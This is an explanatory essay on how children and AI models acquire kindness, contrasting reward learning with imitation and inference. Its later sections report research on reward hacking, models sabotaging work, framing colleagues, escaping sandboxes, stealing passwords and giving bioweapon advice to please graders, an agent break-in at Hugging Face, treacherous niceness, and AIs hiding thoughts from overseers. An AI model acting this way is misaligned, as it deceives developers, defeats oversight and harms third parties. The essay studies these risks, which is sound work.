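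Mark Ho and colleagues (2019) found that people who teach with rewards and punishments do give feedback of this kind, and that a simple reward learner can get stuck in such loops. A trainer could avoid the problem by making the frown as strong as the praise. But people seem to use praise and blame mainly to communicate. Leo's father means "yes, that's what you should do with the ball", and expects Leo to understand that not taking it in the first place would have been better.

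Byrnes's account can accommodate this, because approval reward depends on what Leo thinks his father feels about him. If Leo realises his father is getting tired of the game, he will find the next "well done" less rewarding. But this means Leo has to work out what his father wants before the reward can teach him anything useful. As he gets better at this, we can explain less of his learning by counting smiles and frowns.

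### Thoughts that nobody can reward

Parents also can't see their children's thoughts, including, as Byrnes pointed out, defiant ones. A boy who admits to breaking a window may be thinking about the neighbour or about avoiding a worse punishment, and his parents will probably praise him equally for both. Praise can also fail in other ways, according to *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*. A child whose misbehaviour goes unnoticed may receive praise he hasn't earned, and a child who is annoyed with his parents may even find their praise unpleasant. A child's own reward function avoids these problems because it can respond directly to his thoughts.

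But this account can't yet explain why some children enjoy defiant thoughts. To explain that, we would need to know what in the brain makes a thought rewarding, and Byrnes says scientists don't yet know. He thinks the answer will be convoluted. Until someone finds it, saying that the boy's reward function favours defiance adds little to saying that he likes being defiant.

### Could any motive be a reward?

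More generally, a theory excludes nothing if its proponents can add a new reward after every surprising result. This worry is much like the earlier one that it might be empty to say people do what they most want.

de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, shows why this is hard to avoid. We could restrict reward to a short innate list, such as food, sex and freedom from injury. The theory would then exclude a great deal, but it would treat love and science as mere means to the things on the list. Or we could count whatever people want for its own sake, including their children's happiness. But people have to learn many of these goals, and if learning requires a reward, we need some earlier reward to explain how they learned them.

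His own solution treats reward signals as evidence. We use the light on our retinas to judge how far away an object is, but that light isn't what we're trying to see. In the same way, he thinks, the mind uses a pleasant signal to estimate how good something is. A person can then discount a signal she knows to be misleading, as she discounts an optical illusion. This would explain why people refuse drugs they know would feel wonderful. But it doesn't explain which things people can come to regard as good, so it doesn't answer the worry that the account excludes nothing.

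Independent evidence could show whether a stranger's relief is rewarding. In monkeys, dopamine neurons first fire when juice arrives. After the animal learns that a light predicts the juice, they fire at the light instead. If a stranger's relief is rewarding, a similar signal should appear when the relief is unexpected and then move to whatever predicts it. Lockwood and colleagues found part of this pattern. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward learning, tracked how much better or worse the outcome was than expected, and the response was similar whether the shocks were for the stranger or the participant. This suggests that other people's pain can drive learning in adults, though not that it does so from birth.

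A reward should also reinforce more than one kind of act. If we infer from a woman's donations that she finds strangers' relief rewarding, we should expect her to learn to press an unfamiliar button that relieves a stranger, and to stop when it no longer does. If the reward function is innate, genes have to build it, so it can't include a separate reward for something as specific as returning library books. None of these theories could easily explain someone who helped people for years but never learned anything from whether her help had worked.

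### Two accounts that don't start from reward

Max Kleiman-Weiner, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum (2017) propose that children learn values by working out what other people care about. In a simple version, a person values an outcome at

U = own payoff + w × other person's payoff

where *w* is the weight she gives to the other person's welfare. Suppose Priya sees her aunt give up 2 to bring a neighbour 5. If her aunt acts on this rule, *w* must be at least 2/5, or 0.4. If her aunt won't give up 4 to bring him 5, *w* must be at most 0.8. Priya might guess 0.6. Her own weight has been 0.2, but she loves and respects her aunt, so she moves halfway, to 0.4. She has become kinder without anyone rewarding her for it.

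This model explains how a child could learn a great deal from a few examples. Once Priya has worked out how her aunt weighs neighbours' interests, she can apply the weights to situations new to both of them. In the full model, she can also infer general principles, such as treating all relatives alike, and adjust her values to fit her own attachments. But the model assumes that she wants her values to match those of people she cares about, and Byrnes would say that this wish comes from a social drive. So the model may explain which values Priya adopts without referring to reward, but it may still need reward to explain why she adopts any.

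In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Joel Leibo and colleagues propose that people decide what to do by completing patterns they have learned from their culture, much as a language model continues a text. In effect, a person asks what someone like her does in a situation like this, and does it. Praise and punishment help to establish which behaviour counts as appropriate, but she doesn't need to find the behaviour rewarding to do it.

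The theory that people act by completing learned patterns is the closest to the reader's suggestion that people absorb kindness without reward. It easily explains why people follow customs they have never thought about, but it has more trouble explaining temptation. If a man knows what a decent person would do and doesn't do it, the theory implies that he completed a different pattern, such as "people like me look after themselves". Without independent evidence of which patterns he has learned, this explanation could fit anything he did, as could a reward function that can contain anything.

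### Returning a borrowed drill

Priya has borrowed a drill from her neighbour Sam, who has forgotten about it. Returning it means a walk in the rain, a loss of 2 for her, but is worth 6 to Sam. If she acts from a reward habit, she goes because returning things has usually earned her thanks. If she plans and has a social drive, she goes because she would like Sam to have his drill. If she follows the inference model, she goes because 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, which is more than 2. Before she learned from her aunt, the result would have been 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, and she would have stayed at home. If she is completing a pattern, she goes because borrowers return what they borrow.

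All four accounts predict that she will return it, so we can't learn which is right by watching her do so. Their predictions differ when the circumstances change.

| What changes | Reward habit | Planning with a social drive | Inferred weights | Pattern completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam has a better drill and hardly wants this one | Still returns it | Keeps it | Keeps it | Still returns it |
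| Nobody has thanked her for returning things in years | Gradually stops | Carries on if she still likes people to have what they need | Carries on | Carries on |
| She moves to a street where people keep tools until the owner asks | Returns it at first | Returns it if the owner needs it | Returns it if the owner needs it | Keeps it until the owner asks |
| She discovers that her aunt cheats her neighbours | Carries on at first | Depends on the drive | May stop at once | Carries on if most people do |

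The first row applies the test of the full rat to Priya. Researchers could let people borrow something, tell them privately that the owner no longer wants it, and see who still returns it. Those who did might be following a habit or a custom. Researchers could then change the local custom to help distinguish the two. People who complete patterns should adapt as soon as they recognise the new pattern, while a habit learned through reward would take time to fade.

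Inferred weights are much harder to distinguish from Byrnes's social drives. If Priya acts only from sympathy for Sam, her aunt's cheating should make no difference. But Byrnes also thinks we take pride in the things that people we admire value, so if Priya still admires her aunt, he could also predict that she will become less scrupulous.

One way to test these two explanations would be to study people who love and respect someone but care unusually little about approval. If Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum are right, these people should still move their own values towards that person's. If people make this change mainly because they want approval, those who care little about it should be able to say exactly how much the person cares about the neighbours but still keep the drill.

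## What happens in language models trained by imitation and then by reward?

Pattern completion comes close to a literal description of how a language model works, whether or not it explains why Priya returns the drill. In imitative pretraining, a program learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of human text. If people usually follow "the cashier handed the spare note" with "back", the program learns to predict "back", and that prediction directly becomes its output. Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 2*, calls this a magical way of turning observations into behaviour, and thinks nothing like it happens in brains. When Leo hears his father say "thank you", he learns to expect certain sounds. To say it himself, he has to send commands to his mouth, and according to Byrnes he will do that only if he wants to.

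A language model can therefore produce kind text without any wish to copy kind people. Byrnes thinks the model also picks up human-like desires, habits and beliefs through imitation, because these helped produce the text, so he doesn't conclude that its kindness is only superficial. So kindness probably does spread without reward, as the reader suggested, though in language models rather than in children.

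But after imitation, companies train their models by reward, and Byrnes expects that enough reward for success would gradually remove the models' kindness.

### Byrnes's three stages

Byrnes illustrates this with three pie charts that divide a model's behaviour into three kinds: behaviour that is nice and stays nice, behaviour that is nice only until betrayal is advantageous, and behaviour that is incoherent, grumpy or otherwise unhelpful. He gives no figures, so the numbers in this table are invented.

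| Behaviour | After pretraining | After human feedback | After reward for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice, and stays nice | 40% | 90% | 66% |
| Nice until betrayal pays | 4% | 9% | 34% |
| Everything else | 56% | 1% | 0% |

After pretraining, lasting niceness is ten times as common as niceness that turns to treachery when circumstances change, because people who write kindly do not usually turn on each other. The company then rewards answers that human judges like. This removes most of the unhelpful behaviour, but the judges can't tell the two kinds of niceness apart, so both become more common in the same proportion.

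In the last stage, the company rewards success at tasks that a program can check, such as passing the tests for a piece of code. Cheating the checker can now earn reward, so treachery grows at the expense of everything else. Suppose each round of this training multiplies the ratio of treacherous to lasting niceness by 1.5. After four rounds, the ratio has risen from 0.1 to about 0.5, as in the table, and after six, treacherous niceness is more common than lasting niceness. If better-designed tasks cut the multiplier to 1.05, treacherous niceness would be only about 11% of the combined total after four rounds. Byrnes thinks companies can lose less niceness for each gain in competence, but he doesn't know whether they can avoid losing any.

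He calls the charts an oversimplified schematic, and nobody has measured the slices. Measuring them would be hard because the first two kinds of behaviour look identical until there is a chance to betray someone. He based the last stage partly on his general argument about minds without social drives and partly on reports from heavy users that newer models lied and cheated more.

Byrnes also thought, in 2025, that models still got almost all their abilities from imitation. He guessed that an untrained model asked for a difficult proof would produce a correct one with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, a pretrained model with probability 0.1%, and a model that had also been through both kinds of reward training with probability 30%. On these figures, pretraining accounts for about 95% of the improvement, measured in powers of ten, but the later training still makes a correct proof 300 times as likely. It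 could do the same for a treacherous habit that was rare after pretraining, so imitation can supply most of a model's abilities without determining how it behaves.

### Do models that reason cooperate less?

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and companies train them heavily by rewarding success. If Byrnes is right, they should be less cooperative than models without this training. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) takes its title and a public goods game from Rand, Greene and Nowak's experiments on people. In this game, the models had to contribute all of their 100 points or none. Li and Shirado also used a prisoner's dilemma and a dictator game, and ran each game 100 times with each model.

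| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Cooperates in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperates in public goods game | Share given away in dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

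In all four families, the reasoning version cooperated less. When the public goods game lasted ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 did better than GPT-4o by free-riding, and GPT-4o gradually cooperated less.

This looks like Byrnes's last stage, but Li and Shirado produced a similar drop in GPT-4o without training it, so further reward for success can't explain theirs. When they made it write out five or six steps before choosing, its cooperation fell by about 60%. Asking it to reflect on its answer and respond again had almost the same effect.

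Imitation might explain it instead. Human writing that analyses a public goods game step by step often concludes that a self-interested player should contribute nothing, and a model that imitates this analysis may reach the same conclusion. In one trial, the last of GPT-4o's five steps was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", though nobody had told it to be selfish. The results for Claude also suggest that thinking needn't destroy cooperation. When Li and Shirado turned on the thinking mode of a single Claude model, cooperation in the two yes-or-no games fell by only a few points.

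In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and joined either a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another, or a group without this option. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and split the result equally among its members. With all seven players in one group, a player would get back only about 0.23 tokens for each token contributed.

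The researchers counted anyone who gave five tokens or fewer as a free-rider. The four ordinary models never free-rode, while o1-mini did so 69% of the time and o1-preview 51%. But o3-mini, another reasoning model, fits the pattern badly. Its free-riding went from 7% to 0% to 30% as the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to medium to high, while its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. (The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from a single run each.)

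Results for DeepSeek-V3 also differ between experiments. It cooperated in only 23% of Li and Shirado's public goods games, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that it gave an average of 14.3 out of 20 tokens and never free-rode. The second game was repeated and offered rewards, so a model might behave differently in it. Still, these results make it hard to say how cooperative DeepSeek-V3 is in general.

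The models' explanations are no clearer. o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, and the researchers contrast this with Llama-3.3-70B, which contributed more than any other model. But in the passage they quote, Llama also mentioned its own payoff and wrote that a large contribution might encourage others to reward it. A person who gave those reasons would sound like Byrnes's self-interested cooperator, who is kind only as long as it benefits them.

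All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and they were playing for points they could not spend. Byrnes was worried about a model that behaves well until it can gain by cheating. He did not predict open free-riding, and a test of his concern must give the model an opportunity to cheat.

### Rewarding a model for cheating

*Reward hacking* means earning a reward without doing the task as its designers intended. For example, a model asked to write a program might make the tests stop early and report success. MIRI, an institute that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, says in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that current AI agents often cheat this way, sometimes after being told not to.

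Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on the company's own coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, these models sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and faked good behaviour.

Golechha, Black and Bloom, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce this with models that anyone can download. For *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models on coding problems with three built-in ways to cheat. In one version, they described the cheats and told the models not to use them, but all four models learned to use them anyway.

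Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In the worst-behaved runs of this version, the overall rate across the tests was between 4% and 6.4%. On one test, where models could frame a colleague, the rate ranged from 4% to 27%. In another version, the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts describing the tricks. One of the smaller Olmo models then framed the colleague 65% of the time. But when the researchers combined the two versions, the largest GPT-OSS model behaved slightly better than before.

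The invented articles made two of the models behave worse before reward training began. This complicates Byrnes's account, in which imitation makes models nice and reward threatens that niceness. A model can pick up bad conduct as well as good from text, just as Leo would in a violent home.

A model still learned to cheat when Golechha and colleagues penalised it for drifting too far from its original behaviour, even though such a penalty might be expected to keep it honest. With the penalty, its chain of thought more often read like a genuine attempt to solve the problem, so a developer who relied on reading that reasoning would have seen fewer signs of cheating.

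MacDiarmid and colleagues found several ways to prevent the wider misbehaviour, including *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheats and gets the reward, but it doesn't misbehave elsewhere. Toys and praise had different effects on toddlers' helping, perhaps because they changed what the children thought they were doing. Inoculation prompting may similarly change what the model learns from cheating. A model that has absorbed the human view that cheaters are bad people may learn from its own cheating that it is one, unless developers tell it that the cheating is part of the exercise.

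The closest match to Byrnes's prediction is in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026). Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew were easy to cheat. In simulated hacking tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole passwords and attacked other organisations' computers to get the answers, even after describing those computers as real. It also gave advice on biological weapons when it thought a grader wanted this. In tests without an obvious grader, it seemed perfectly well behaved.

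The version they started from never made an unauthorised attack in these simulations. Comparing the same model before and after gives much better evidence about the effect of reward than comparing GPT-4o with o1. However, the result shows what happens when cheating often succeeds, and doesn't show that every reward for success has this effect. Qi and colleagues also found no sign that the model tried to preserve itself or cared about reward beyond the current task, so it was less of a schemer than the future AI that Byrnes describes.

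We also don't know what goals such a model has. OpenAI uses the term *reward-seeking* for a model that works out what its grader rewards and acts accordingly, and notes that the model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Similarly, a child might smile at her father because she loves his praise or because she wants sweets. Both kinds of model would behave alike in training, but only the one that seeks approval as a means would stop seeking it once it could reach its goal another way.

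### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. We can't identify the cause from this incident alone, because the agents' training on human text, their training by reward and the hacking test itself might each have contributed. To find the cause, we would need to compare similar agents that differed in only one of these ways. Qi and colleagues made such a comparison in a simulation based on the incident. The model that had learned to cheat tried to fetch the answers through Hugging Face and to take over the grader, while the model they started from made no unauthorised attacks. They tentatively concluded that reward hacking in training was a plausible risk factor behind recent incidents of this kind.

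### Could a good upbringing be enough?

If culture alone can instil lasting kindness, AI developers may only need to train their models on examples of decent behaviour and on tasks that don't reward cheating. If lasting kindness requires social drives, developers will have to write a reward function that supplies them. Byrnes says nobody knows how to do this.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that an AI can achieve impressive things in only two ways. It can imitate skilled people, or it can have desires about the future and search for actions that would fulfil them, which he calls consequentialism. He argues that an AI that relies on consequentialism will lie and steal whenever this helps, unless its designers have found a way to prevent it. He considers imitation safer, but he doesn't think it can take an AI far beyond what people already know. He therefore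 concludes that someone will use consequentialism to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), either by changing language models or by replacing them.

One commenter asked Byrnes how he knew there were only two methods. He answered that if there were another, lots of people would be working on it and he would have heard. This is a weak reason. Another commenter pointed out that people change their minds when something surprises them, which seems to be neither imitation nor a ruthless search for results.

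The most important objection in the comments is that an AI that starts by imitating humans might learn to pursue goals and still have human-like ones. People can found companies and invent sciences without being ruthless. Byrnes replied by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asking whether they would invent new sciences as our ancestors did. He doubts that present models could. To do so, models would have to keep learning from their own ideas, and something would have to select the good ones. He thinks the selection would have to depend on what works, so the influence of human text would fade over time.

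A more hopeful commenter suggested that developers could keep training the models' character throughout. To see why this might help, suppose each round of learning replaces a tenth of whatever shapes a model's behaviour. If none of the new material concerns character, the original training's share falls to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, after 50 rounds. But if a fifth of the new material in each round concerns character, the original training and the later character training together never account for less than 20%. The woman who moved to the city kept part of her honesty in the same way, because one source of reward continued.

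Even a constant share of character training would not solve the problem from Byrnes's charts, since the trainers might be rewarding niceness that lasts only until betrayal becomes advantageous. The same commenter replied that people interpret new experiences through the values they already have, and that a model that began with a good character might do the same, which would help keep it honest. The commenter thought such methods were more likely than not to produce nice AIs, but was more nervous about superintelligence.

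Another commenter thought Byrnes was making kindness too mysterious. People evolved under pressure to seem like good allies, and most ended up being good allies, perhaps because it is hard to fake friendship for years. If developers put AIs under similar pressure, they might get a similar result, especially since they can watch everything an AI does and look inside it.

Byrnes doubts that faking is hard for someone who doesn't mind doing it, since people can discuss the plot of a television drama and then its actors without confusing the two. He also thinks the comparison with evolution is misleading. Evolution selected our reward function, whereas programmers normally write an AI's reward function, and training changes only what the AI learns from it. If programmers punish an AI for the bad thoughts they find inside it, they may teach it to hide those thoughts.

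The envelope game suggests that much of this disagreement is about what overseers can see. Ana has a reason not to look only if Ben can tell whether she looks. If developers could reliably see when an AI was considering betrayal, and the AI couldn't learn to hide it, pressure to be trustworthy might work on the AI as it did on us. Byrnes accepts that this could matter and says his argument assumes nobody can read the AI's thoughts.

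Someone also asked whether Byrnes would change his mind if models stayed kind as reward came to dominate their training. He said he would definitely be confused if a company trained a model only by rewarding success, with no pretraining, and it wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model stayed kind after so much reward training that its chain of thought no longer resembled human language. Both cases would be useful tests of his view, though he added that being confused would not necessarily mean changing his mind.

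### Would Approval Reward make an AI kind?

The obvious candidate to build in is Approval Reward, a drive that Byrnes thinks makes people care what others think of them. It differs from rewarding good behaviour. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he imagines secretly pressing a reward button whenever he notices a robot following the rules. He thinks the robot would learn to want to be noticed following them, and would feel no pride in following them when he was away. People do feel that pride, because Approval Reward responds to their thoughts as well as to what others see.

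Byrnes thinks institutions work because perhaps 99% of people take pride in following norms and will go to some trouble to stop the rest from undermining them. Someone has to maintain the good incentives that Barnett expects to keep most people honest, and a society of AIs without this pride would have no police or judges it could trust.

Even so, Byrnes has "strong concerns" about giving Approval Reward to an AI. Scientists haven't worked out in detail how it operates in people. A company might also leave it out for competitive reasons. And an AI might learn to satisfy the drive without being kind, either by deceiving the people whose approval it wanted or by altering itself. One reader claimed to have done something similar, replacing the imagined person whose approval mattered with a fictional character of their choosing and coming to feel proud of selfish acts. An AI that could edit its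 own mind might find this much easier.

Byrnes also considers it possible that social drives produce a nice person only in someone who grows up with a human body, at human speed, in a human community. If so, AI designers would need to provide a similar upbringing as well as a reward function.
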